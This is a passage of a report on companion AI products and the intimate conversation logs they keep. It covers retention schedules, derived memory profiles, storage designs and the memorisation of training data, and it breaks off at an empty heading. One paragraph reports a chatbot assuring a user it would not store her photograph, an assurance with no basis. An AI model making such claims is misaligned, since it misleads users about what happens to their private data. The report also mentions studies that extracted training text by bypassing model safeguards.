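# Intimate conversation logs in companion AI: security, retention and training risks

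## What companion AI products record and who can reach it

Companion AI is language-model software that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. Users type or talk to a named character, often one they designed, and it answers at any hour, for months or years. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Companion hardware consists of dolls, robots, toys and sex toys that connect to the same software.

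Most companion AI products store intimate conversation logs, which are records of what a user and a companion said, with any audio, images and metadata (times, device details, account numbers). The contents are unusually private. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviewees had told an AI partner about many personal matters, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories, finances, political opinions, medical conditions and gossip about other people.

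### The Emily doll

Lovense, a Singapore-based maker of app-connected sex toys, showed a life-size doll called Emily at the CES electronics fair in January 2026. According to Engadget's *Lovense launches an AI 'companion doll' at CES*, motors in the head move the mouth and face, and the owner can message the same character through the Lovense app when away from the doll. Lovense's main selling point is that details of earlier conversations carry over into later ones, and the company promises that the bond will deepen as these details accumulate.

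Lovense keeps that memory outside the doll. In a mirrored copy of its product page, *interactive ai robot sex doll*, the company describes it as "securely stored in the cloud via the Lovense Remote App", so that an owner who buys a new body gets the old character back. The doll had no price or release date when Stuff's *Is this AI sex robot the future of companionship?* covered it in January 2026.

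### The path of one sentence

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation. In ordinary use it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the operator stores the conversation and sends parts of it back to the model with every new message. A companion with a memory therefore requires stored records, either on a phone or on a server.

Suppose an owner says to a doll, "I still haven't told my wife about the test result."

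Miko, a talking robot for children, may capture the voices of people nearby as well as the speaker's, according to the company's *Privacy policy*. The company may receive recordings to transcribe them, and it promises to delete the audio files immediately afterward. It also reserves the right to use "this data" to improve its voice recognition, but the policy does not make clear whether that means the audio, the text or both. Other designs keep audio off the operator's server. ToyTalk, the classroom toy system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), uses the user's browser for speech recognition and has no speech-recognition service on its server.

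The phone app usually holds the login and a readable chat history. Apps and websites also often contain code from analytics companies that measures how people use them. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and captured the traffic. Seventeen sites sent information to at least one outside company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which reconstructs what a visitor saw on screen and plays no part in answering the user. The sample included Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where users talk to characters, but no mobile apps, so the counts do not apply to a doll's phone app.

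The maker's server combines the user's sentence with other text before sending it to the model. It adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions for the character's persona and limits. It also adds recent messages and companion memory, the stored facts and summaries about the user that go back to the model in later conversations. Jazlan and colleagues explain that some of these memories are facts the user asked the chatbot to keep, while the provider's software infers others from past chats. In ToyTalk, the model receives the 12 most recent messages, or six exchanges, plus a machine-written running summary of earlier messages. A confession drops out of the recent messages after six exchanges but may remain in the summary long afterwards.

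The maker may also build a derived profile, a stored set of traits, moods or relationships that its software infers from the conversations. Lovense's companion software analyses the tone of a conversation and the user's mood to adjust a connected toy's movements, according to Erotic Trade Only's *Lovense unveils AI companion*. A mood estimate may be discarded within seconds, but it leaves a record if the server saves it under the user's account. Makers can also collect material for a profile before the first chat. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, one of the largest companion apps, starts new users on a lengthy survey about their desires and mental health.

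The company that makes a companion product may not own the model it runs on. Some products are wrappers, apps that add a persona, accounts and storage to another company's model. For each reply, a wrapper has to send that supplier whatever the model needs, such as hidden instructions, recent messages and memories. Kumma, an AI teddy bear, is an example. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker after the consumer group PIRG reported that the toy gave minors questionable advice, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Buyers may have no way to find out who supplies the model. Lovense calls Emily's AI engine proprietary, which does not establish whose model it uses. In a letter to Miko (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had to ask which models the company's robots use.

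Finally, speech software converts the text reply to audio, which can leave another file. The senators' staff tested a Miko 3 robot and found that anyone could download its audio responses, which included Miko's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children. The replies alone can reveal a good deal, because a companion often restates what the user has just confided.

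For the sentence about the test result, the copies might look like this:

| Copy | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Audio | The owner's voice, the words, anyone talking nearby |
| Transcript | The exact sentence, with a time and an account number |
| Companion memory | "Married. Had a medical test. Wife does not know." |
| Derived profile | "Anxious about health; conceals things at home" |
| Analytics record | The chat's identifier, perhaps an email address or on-screen text |
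| Reply | A spoken answer that mentions the result and the wife |
| Backup | Any of the above, as it stood on the day of the copy |

Deleting the transcript does not by itself remove the other rows. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked Miko how it erases a child's data from backups, logs and third-party systems.

Sue Ennis, president of the American doll maker RealDoll, told SEXTECHGUIDE in *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026) that the company's next robots will share memory between doll and app but store everything on the user's own device. She also said the company does not read conversations. These are the company's own claims about a product that only 12 owners were testing in October 2026. Even with local storage, every message is still sent to a remote server if the model runs there.

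### Who can reach the copies

Outsiders sometimes need little skill to reach these records. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) summarised researchers' findings that Bondu, which makes a conversational toy, left children's chat transcripts and personal data reachable through a public portal. Outsiders can also take control of another person's account without permission, known as account takeover, and in 2025 Lovense had to fix a flaw that allowed this. *Whisper Leak* (2025) demonstrated on 28 language models that someone who can watch the network can infer a conversation's topic from patterns in encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. Sending words in batches, injecting extra packets and adding random padding weakened the attack but did not stop it.

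The terms and privacy policies of some companion AI products allow staff to view user content. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents for six romantic AI platforms, three Western (Grok's Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). All three Western companies reserve the right for "authorised personnel" to view or review content, a phrase broad enough to cover contractors.

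Companion AI data can also reach suppliers of models, speech software, hosting and analytics. All six platforms acknowledge sharing data with third parties, but none explains in detail what triggers the sharing, how often it happens or what technical limits apply. A U.S. Senate (2026) document from Kirsten Gillibrand's office lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, third-party chatbots and text-to-speech in AI toys as security concerns for children's data.

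Partners and relatives can read the conversations if they can get into the user's phone. Five of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed had a human partner as well as an AI one. One woman had bought rings to mark her marriage to her chatbot and avoided wearing them when her husband was home. For someone in her position, an unlocked phone may be a more immediate risk than a hacker. Some toys give families access by design. Bondu, for example, lets parents check what their children have said.

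Courts and police can demand the records a company holds. Grok and Replika list law enforcement among possible recipients, and the Chinese platforms generally list government or regulatory bodies. Maoxiang and Zhumengdao also cite laws that require them to keep logs. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that American law protects a conversation with a spouse from compelled testimony, but not a conversation with an AI partner.

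The company can also be sold. Nomi's terms permit the use of user content in the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service, which Zhan and colleagues read as turning chat histories into corporate assets. Another interviewee trusted Nomi because it was small and he had talked to its chief executive, but under that clause his conversations could pass to people he has never met.

### Why a leaked log does more harm than a leaked password

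A leaked log that reveals a sexual history or a diagnosis stays damaging for as long as anyone keeps a copy, because the user cannot change those facts the way they could change a stolen password. Such a log is also suited to blackmail, since the blackmailer can keep a copy after being paid and make the same threat again. Even people who have done nothing wrong can be blackmailed if the log contains something that a parent, spouse or employer does not know.

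Logs also expose people who never opened an account. The wife in the example has not been told that the record exists and has no practical way to ask for its deletion. Ma and colleagues heard from some users who tried to protect others by masking faces in photographs or giving friends false names, but this protection depends entirely on the user's care.

A log is often easy to link to a real person because the operator has already linked them. All six platforms that Zhan and colleagues examined collect account, communication and technical data. Jazlan and colleagues found chatbot sites passing names and email addresses to outside companies, in some cases as hashed emails. Hashing scrambles an address the same way every time, so a recipient that already holds the address can hash it and match the two. Age checks add stronger links. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a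 Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) quotes Reddit users who balked at handing over identity documents or selfies to talk to imaginary characters, including one who noted that nobody can get a new ID "at the drop of a hat".

### What users fear, and why they confide anyway

Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, recruited between April and July 2025 through Reddit, Discord, the Chinese network Rednote and direct contact. All 17 said their privacy limits loosened as they grew closer to the companion. The most common fear, shared by 11, was that other people, especially friends, family or colleagues, would see the conversations. One man worried about users who had discovered through Nomi that they were gay, and what would happen if their parents or wives found out. Seven were concerned about surveillance by the platform, and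 six about gaps in the law.

In February and March 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users aged 18 to 44, ten of whom mainly used Replika. They distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, from vertical privacy, which concerns companies and institutions. A companion compares well with a friend on horizontal privacy because it has no acquaintances in common with the user, does not judge and cannot gossip. One interviewee said "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". People in Ma and colleagues' study reasoned the same way, one of them because acquaintances had passed around screenshots of her chats. Attitudes to vertical privacy were more mixed, ranging from trust to resignation, and one user said the company worried them more than the technology did.

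The horizontal argument holds that users can confide in a companion without their friends and relatives finding out. That is true of the character but not of the system, because the operator also receives whatever a user tells the companion, and a breach can expose the log to those same friends and relatives. The chatbot's assurances about what happens to the data are also unreliable. When one of Ma and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to send a photograph, the chatbot replied that it would not store the picture, and she sent it. That reply was generated text and gave her no reliable information about what the server would store.

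Azam and colleagues analyzed 2,909 public posts from 79 Reddit communities, written between November 2024 and November 2025. They found four recurring complaints. Users objected to excessive identity demands at sign-up, came to see their chats as a diary that nobody else should read, felt watched because privacy signals were unclear or contradictory, and discovered that deletion was not final. One user kept getting notifications from a bot after clearing and archiving its chat. Because the team searched for privacy terms, the posts can't be used to estimate what share of users have these concerns. The interview counts are not population rates either, because they come from small groups of adult volunteers, many of them recruited in companion communities. Ma and colleagues turned away many minors who wanted to take part.

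Some users fear losing their data as well as having it exposed. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees worried more about a platform losing their data than about it collecting too much. Of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed, 11 stressed the importance of preserving the memory of a relationship after it ended, often through screenshots or exported chats. One man who had moved his AI partner to a new service left everything on the old one because "that body is still part of her in a way".

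## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

A companion AI has to remember facts between conversations, but its operator may not need to keep the conversations themselves. Data minimisation, which privacy laws often require, means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. To apply it, the operator lists the fields in the database and, for each one, states a purpose, chooses where to store the data, sets a retention period (how long a record exists before deletion, backups included), separates the data from the user's identity, and then tests that deletion removes every copy.

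### Drawing up the schedule

The list should include data that engineers tend to treat as part of the system's internal workings. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) count summaries, inferred facts and embeddings (strings of numbers that let software search text by meaning) as private data in their own right.

A purpose helps set a retention period only if it has an end. "Answering the next few messages" ends within the hour, but "improving the service" never ends, so it justifies keeping anything forever. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says small organisations in particular struggle with this step. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers that 32 regulators gathered from 764 organisations. One organisation could not work out which period suited which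 use, so it applied the longest to everything. Others used what the board calls a "data deletion matrix", which lists the legal basis and retention period for each type of data.

A simplified matrix for an imaginary companion service might look like this. The periods are illustrations and come from no standard.

| Field | Purpose | Where it lives | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's voice | Transcription | Server's working memory | Seconds |
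| Spoken reply | Playback | Phone or doll | Until played |
| Message text | Context for later replies | Server, encrypted | 30 days |
| Companion memory | Continuity | Phone, with an encrypted copy on the server | Until the user deletes it, with a yearly review |
| Mood estimate | Adjusting tone | Server's working memory | One session |
| Email and payment details | Login and billing | Separate database | Life of the account, plus any tax period |
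| Safety flag and extract | Review of a threat or report | Restricted database | 90 days |
| Error record without message text | Debugging | Server | 14 days |
| Backups | Recovery | Separate site | 30 days |

The operator separates chats from identity by filing them under a random number and keeping the table that links numbers to names elsewhere, under different access rights. An engineer who opens the chat database, or a thief who copies only that database, then sees no email addresses. The text can still identify the user, since people mention their names, jobs and spouses' illnesses. Several regulators in the EDPB review found organisations answering erasure requests by partly masking the data or swapping an identifier, which does not meet the legal requirement for deletion.

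Backups cause the most trouble at the testing stage. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about them, and many organisations had no specific procedure and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always wise, because a company needs an intact copy to recover from ransomware. A company that leaves its backups unedited should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Another common method is to encrypt each user's records with a separate key. Destroying the key makes that user's records unreadable in every backup at once, provided the backups don't also contain the key.

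An operator can test deletion with a dummy account. A tester tells the companion an invented fact, deletes the account, and looks for that fact in the live database, the search index, the memory store and a freshly restored backup. The search has to cover paraphrases, because a summary may have reworded the fact. The operator can't search a supplier's systems this way, so it needs written confirmation of deletion and a contract that fixes the supplier's retention period. Under Chung and Badhe's scoring rule, a control that a company asserts but nobody can inspect rates no higher than "nominal". A privacy policy's promise to delete data is such a control until someone runs the test and keeps the result.

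### How the period changes the size of a leak

Suppose a service has 100,000 daily users who each send 50 messages a day, for a total of 5 million. If it deletes messages after one day, it holds 5 million at a time. Keeping them for 30 days raises that to 150 million, and keeping everything for two years raises it to 3.65 billion. Storing the companion's replies roughly doubles each figure.

Backups extend the retention period. Under the schedule above, a message is deleted from the live database after 30 days, but the last backup containing it is kept for another 30. The actual retention period is therefore up to 60 days, and the company may hold 300 million messages.

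If a company keeps every conversation, a single mistake can also expose all of them. Bondu's toy portal, described in the previous section, contained "transcripts of virtually every conversation" that children had had with the toy, according to a WIRED report that Senator Hassan quoted in a letter to the company. A 30-day retention limit would not have closed the portal, but older conversations would already have been deleted.

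Short retention does not protect messages in transit. A companion service often passes messages through a queue on their way to the model, and anyone who can read an open queue sees each message as it arrives. The leak from the Chattee and GiMe companion apps posed this danger. The one-day rule protects only what users said before an intruder arrived. An intruder who watches this imaginary service for 30 days collects 150 million messages whether the company deletes them after a day or never.

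### Comparing the storage designs

Five designs reduce what an operator stores or who can read it. They address different threats, so a product may need several of them.

| Design | Protects against | Leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Server breaches, operator's staff, suppliers | Anyone with access to the device or its backups | Slower replies and weaker recall |
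| Encryption with keys the user holds | Theft or inspection of stored data | Text that the server's model is processing | A lost key means a lost history |
| Confidential computing | The cloud host and its administrators | Anything the operator's own software logs | Some throughput and careful engineering |
| Deleting audio after transcription | Exposure of voices and background speech | The words | No second attempt at a bad transcription |
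| Memory the user can see and edit | Wrong or unwanted entries | Whatever the page leaves out, and any intruder | Interface work, and effort from the user |

#### Can a companion run on the device?

A companion can run on a small device, but users would notice its limits. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, built one for a children's toy that works entirely offline on an Nvidia Jetson board with 8 GB of memory. They compressed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to fit. Delay was the tightest constraint. The board could process only about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) if it had to begin replying within about two seconds, and about 2,500 if it had five. By comparison, people speaking English take about a quarter of a second on average to answer each other.

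Gupta and Hsu's solution was to postpone the heavy processing. During a conversation the software only looks up relevant memories, and once the child has gone quiet the model rereads the session and writes new ones. They tested this by having a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented children, while GPT-5 graded the results. The toy answered 44% of questions about specific details from past chats, against 28% for the same model without the memory system, 38% for the much older GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-5 with the whole history in view. On questions that required inference, such as which books the child might like, the memory system did worse than the plain model, 49% against 59%. Gupta and Hsu call their model "very weak", and newer small models probably do better, but a toy that misses more than half of the details is far from the companion that Lovense advertises.

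Local models run slowly on cheaper hardware. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. Its best all-round choice, Granite4 Tiny Hybrid, produced 2.5 tokens a second, and 6.4 on the newer Pi 5, so a 50-token reply would take 20 seconds on the first board and about 8 on the second. The model rated highest for teaching, Gemma3 1B, scored no better than chance on a general knowledge test. With only ten tutoring-style questions, run once each, this is thin evidence about companionship, but it suggests that a pleasant conversational manner may not need a large model.

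A companion that runs on the device looks practical on a recent phone if the user accepts less reliable recall, but much less practical in a cheap toy. *As We May Search* (2026) describes small models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, already running in Chrome and on Apple devices.

Chung and Badhe argue that local processing determines only where the computation happens. Memories stored on the device may still be accessible to a repair technician, malware, a backup service or someone who shares the unlocked phone. Many designs also send requests to a server when the local model can't handle them, or send usage reports to the maker. RealDoll's promise to store everything on the user's device would need checking against each of these paths.

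#### Keys the user holds

In this design the phone keeps the key and the server stores only encrypted text, so neither someone who steals the database nor an employee browsing it can read the conversations. The protection stops when the model runs on the server, because the model needs readable text. An ordinary server holds the prompt and the reply unencrypted in memory during processing (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The phone therefore has to decrypt the relevant memories and send them with each message, and the server has to discard them afterwards.

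If the user loses the key, nobody can recover the history. This is a serious drawback because some users fear losing the relationship more than exposing it. A recovery code on paper or a second trusted device reduces the risk of loss, but a spouse may find either one and use it to read the history.

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing reduces the exposure that remains when users hold their own encryption keys. The processor encrypts a running program's memory with keys that the cloud host does not have, and Nvidia's recent chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run language models. In a step called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and a phone can check that signature before it sends anything.

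Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with the protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with a good configuration and by 30–40% with standard software. Most of the difference arose because each instruction the processor sent to the graphics chip took about 12 microseconds longer under protection, and standard software sends many instructions for every token. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the whole step as one batch reduced that to 1.04 times. An operator that needs 100 chips without protection would have to buy about three more to make up for a 3% loss, or 67 more for a 40% loss.

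Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but other measurements are consistent with it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4–8% on the older H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also reports a fairly stable loss. It found, however, that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on, so an operator that plans for average load could run short of capacity at busy times.

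These results cover only speed, since Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee and did not test it. The guarantee also protects against outsiders such as the cloud host. Confidential computing does not stop the operator's own program from writing every chat to a log. Attestation helps only if someone has inspected the program whose measurement the phone accepts.

#### Deleting audio and opening up the memory

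Deleting a recording after transcription removes the user's voice and tone and any background voices, but the transcript still contains what the user confided. A rule for deleting recordings has to cover the companion's speech too, since the files Miko left exposed were its robots' spoken replies.

A memory page lets users find and correct what the system has stored about them. ChatGPT, though a general assistant, has one of the most developed examples. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads past chats and writes a running account of the user, and a summary page where the user can correct details or limit which topics come up. However, *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary may omit information the system has or uses. A companion maker that copies the idea should show every stored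 entry so that users can delete any of them.

### Derived profiles need a separate decision

The phrase in Yildirim's headline comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of what a chatbot's memory contains. Dash, Wu and colleagues asked 80 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe to request their own data under European privacy law and donate it. The files of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memories.

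Only 4% of these memories followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT created the other 96% without one. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memories, and it labelled 28% as personal data under European law and 7% as data in the law's specially protected categories, mostly health. Yet OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the system not to store sensitive facts unless the user asks. The two percentages are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on these legal categories 74% of the time.

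The sorting was more reliable for psychological content, which appeared in 52% of memories. Most of it concerned what people wanted, but some entries described feelings, such as a user's loneliness "despite having friends and family" or a fear of failure. A legal checklist of sensitive data could omit both.

The memories were mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues found that 84% drew directly on users' own words when compared with a person's entire history, but only 47% did when compared with the message that triggered the memory. An AI judge rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, the system saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." A companion that made a similar inference from a sexual role-play could record a sexual orientation the user does not have.

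A saved memory can be accurate and still upset the user. Azam and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose companion had saved entries about her social anxiety and about being unable to have a relationship with a man after a trauma. She asked it to stop adding memories, then to delete everything, and then closed her account.

Profiles also grow quickly. Dash and colleagues' 2,050 memories came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one memory for every 11 messages. At that rate, the imaginary service with 5 million messages a day would write about 446,000 memories a day and 326 million in two years. This estimate is probably too high, since they counted only conversations that produced a memory. Even at a tenth of that rate, a service that deletes its transcripts every night would still hold more than 30 million condensed personal facts after two years.

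The operator should decide on derived profiles separately from transcripts, starting with whether to create them at all. A mood estimate used to adjust one reply has no use after the session. Inferences about health, sexuality or other people seem safest off by default, with the companion asking before it saves one. Each stored entry needs a fixed purpose. OpenAI can now use memories to personalise advertising for users who have that setting on, according to Yildirim, although advertisers do not see the memories. A companion user who confides a fear so that the character will understand it has not obviously agreed to its use in advertising.

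Expiry is harder than it looks. OpenAI's system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That keeps the memory correct, but it also turns a temporary fact into permanent biography. Gupta and Hsu's toy does forget, using a formula from earlier research on human memory:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the number of days since the software last used a memory, and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The software drops the memory when R falls below a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.05, an unused memory lasts three days, and one with a strength of 10 lasts 30 days after its last use. Once the companion has brought up a confession a few times, weekly mentions will keep it stored indefinitely. The formula measures a memory's usefulness to the conversation, not its sensitivity, so it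 can't replace a fixed retention period. Gupta and Hsu did not simulate the passage of days, so they did not test the forgetting rule itself.

Deletion is also difficult, because one line of a summary may draw on a dozen chats. If a user deletes one of them, the cleanest remedy is to rebuild the summary from the others, but a service that keeps chats only briefly no longer has them. Such a service should store memories as separate entries, each with a date and a link to its source, so that it can remove one without rebuilding the rest.

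Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent sensitive memories with a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, human reviewers judged that about nine in ten of the rewritten versions still drew a useful answer. The approach suits a search for information better than a conversation with a companion, where people mean to talk about themselves.

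### The case for keeping the logs

Crisis response, abuse detection, debugging and continuity are all good reasons for operators to keep full conversations. For the first three, narrower records can meet most of the need.

A message about suicide needs a response within moments, so software has to check it as it arrives, and a two-year archive adds almost nothing to that check. Recent context may help, since someone's plans can become more definite over several days, but the 30 days in the schedule above would cover it. After an alert, the operator can keep the relevant extract under restricted access and delete the rest on schedule. On-device processing makes this harder because, although the phone can run the check and show a helpline number, no one at the company will know about the alert.

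Abuse detection works in a similar way for a single threat or illegal image, and a user who reports a problem can attach the messages concerned. The case for retention is stronger for slow patterns such as grooming or escalating coercion, which may look harmless in any one conversation. An operator could keep a running risk score instead of the text, but the score is itself a derived profile, and a reviewer can't tell whether it is fair without the text. The companion can also cause harm. If a character has spent months encouraging a user to stop eating, the logs are the main evidence, and deleting them protects the user's privacy but also shields the company from accountability. Letting users export their own history helps preserve this evidence, except where the user is a child or has died. A court may also order a company to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete on schedule.

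Engineers rarely need the contents of a conversation to debug a system. They can identify most failures from the model version, error code, response time and message length. Chung and Badhe propose a minimal event record of this kind that groups events by feature, policy and software release so that analysts can see what changed after an update. When the fault is in the text itself, the operator can ask the user to submit that exchange, or can reproduce the problem with invented conversations. Rare faults will take longer to find, which seems an acceptable tradeoff for keeping engineers from reading about users' sex lives.

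Continuity is the strongest reason to keep the full history, because companion makers sell recall. In Gupta and Hsu's test, GPT-5 had the full history and missed none of the specific details, a result that no summary is likely to match. But a companion does not need perfect recall to be good company, and users who want every word can keep the archive themselves. The app can save the full history in an encrypted file on the user's phone and send the model only the passages relevant to the conversation. The operator then holds 30 days of text and a list of memories the user has seen, while the user bears the risk that someone else reads the archive on an unlocked phone.

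## Deciding whether to train models on intimate conversations

An operator that deletes messages after 30 days can still preserve their contents for years if it trains a model on them first. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those numbers can store some of the training text. Deleting the log afterwards does not change the parameters.

### Four activities that companies call training

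When a companion AI company asks for permission to use conversations to improve its models, the request can cover pretraining, fine-tuning, learning from ratings or human review, and each of these exposes the conversations to different people.

In pretraining, a developer builds a general model by training it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers cannot audit collections of this size, so a private message can enter one without anyone reading it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set, such as a few thousand flirtatious chats that give a persona its manner. Somebody has to choose and clean those examples, and a company that lacks the hardware or expertise may send them to an outside firm. Learning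 from ratings makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies users or paid raters prefer. In human review, people read samples to check quality or develop safety filters.

| Activity | Who is likely to read the chats | Can the model repeat them later? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Hardly anyone, though engineers can search the collection | Yes, mainly text that occurs many times |
| Fine-tuning a persona | Engineers who prepare the examples, and any outside training firm | Yes |
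| Learning from ratings | Raters and labellers, who see a reply and the messages around it | Yes, if those messages enter the training set |
| Human review | Employees and contractors | Only if the company then trains on the samples |

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority about Replika, gives a rare inside account of these practices. Luka, the American company behind the app, told the authority in May 2023 that users could mark a reply with one of six reactions, such as "love" or "offensive", or rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka collected this feedback along with "snippets", the small parts of a conversation needed to interpret it. It then removed identifiers, shuffled and labelled the snippets, and used them to fine-tune its model. It also used human reviewers to evaluate the model and develop filters. A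 user who tapped "love" under a reply could therefore have contributed some of the surrounding conversation to the training set, probably without realising it.

A companion can remember a user's divorce without anyone training a model on the conversation, because its memory works through the prompt and does not change the model's parameters. If the product is a wrapper around another company's model, a promise not to train on chats needs a contract that also binds that company.

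### How models memorise text

According to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), models learn unusual passages word for word because training penalizes them for each word they predict badly. A model can predict most words from general patterns in language, but not a stranger's phone number or the name of someone's secret boyfriend. The surest way to lower the penalty on such text is to store it.

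Extraction means getting a memorised passage out of a model by prompting it. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a given test fails to extract some memorised passages. An operator that tries and fails to extract its users' chats has therefore not shown that the model did not memorise them, let alone that the model was not trained on them.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure of memorisation called exposure in 2019. An auditor invents a secret, plants it in the training data, and then checks how likely the trained model finds it compared with every other secret of the same form:

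exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the planted secret is a six-digit door code. There are 1,000,000 possible codes, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. If the model assigns the planted code the highest probability, its rank is 1, log₂(1) is 0 and the exposure is about 19.9 bits, the maximum. A rank of 1,000 gives about 10 bits. A rank in the middle gives 1 bit, which is what one would expect if the model had learned nothing about the code. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

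Exposure works well for codes and phone numbers, which have a known set of alternatives, but less well for a confession, because nobody can list everything else a user might have confessed. The maximum score also depends on the number of candidates, so about 10 bits is the maximum in a test with 1,000 candidates but only half the maximum in one with a million.

### What testers have extracted

In 2021 Carlini's group showed that the risk was practical. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that they recovered hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, which produced email addresses and phone numbers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extended the finding to a commercial chatbot, using a technique that raised the rate of leakage by orders of magnitude despite the model's safety training.

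Later commercial models also leaked training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports recovering 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced text from the book only after their safeguards were bypassed. Newer models have since replaced all four. A famous book also probably occurs many times in a pretraining collection, while a private chat may occur once, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often chats would leak. The results do show that safeguards on a finished product do not replace keeping private text out of the training data.

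A companion company is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to pretrain its own. The most useful evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026). Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each occurring 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They fine-tuned four small models of about one to two billion parameters, repeated the training three times, and then gave each model the words that had preceded an address or number to test whether it would supply the rest.

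The models reproduced far more of the secrets when the training data repeated them more often. At five occurrences, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9% of the secrets and LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4%. At ten, they reproduced 88.1% and 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at up to ten occurrences but 61.7% at fifty. To rule out that some secrets were easier to learn, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It reproduced none after one occurrence, 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

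Intimate conversation logs are repetitive. A user who mentions a diagnosis every week does so 52 times a year. Users vary their wording, whereas Noor and colleagues repeated identical passages, so the rates in that study may not apply to these logs.

However, the operator's own software can create exact copies because it adds recent messages and memories to every prompt. If the operator trains on complete prompts, a memory such as "Wife does not know" may appear in every example from that user. At 50 messages a day, that would be 1,500 copies in a 30-day month. Each message also recurs in later prompts until it drops out of the recent history. An operator that trains on chats should remove memories, summaries and repeated history, then search for near-duplicates.

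Training the model to produce only the companion's side of a conversation, with the user's messages as input, may not protect users. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorise personal data that occurs only in the input. The companion's replies also often restate what the user confessed.

Auditors also need to attempt extraction directly, since indirect scores are poor at identifying which secrets will leak. Noor and colleagues compared pairs of secrets in which one had leaked and the other had not. Exposure ranked the leaked secret higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another test, designed to detect whether a text was in the training data, ranked the leaked secret higher only 54% of the time.

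### Has a companion repeated a real user's intimate chat?

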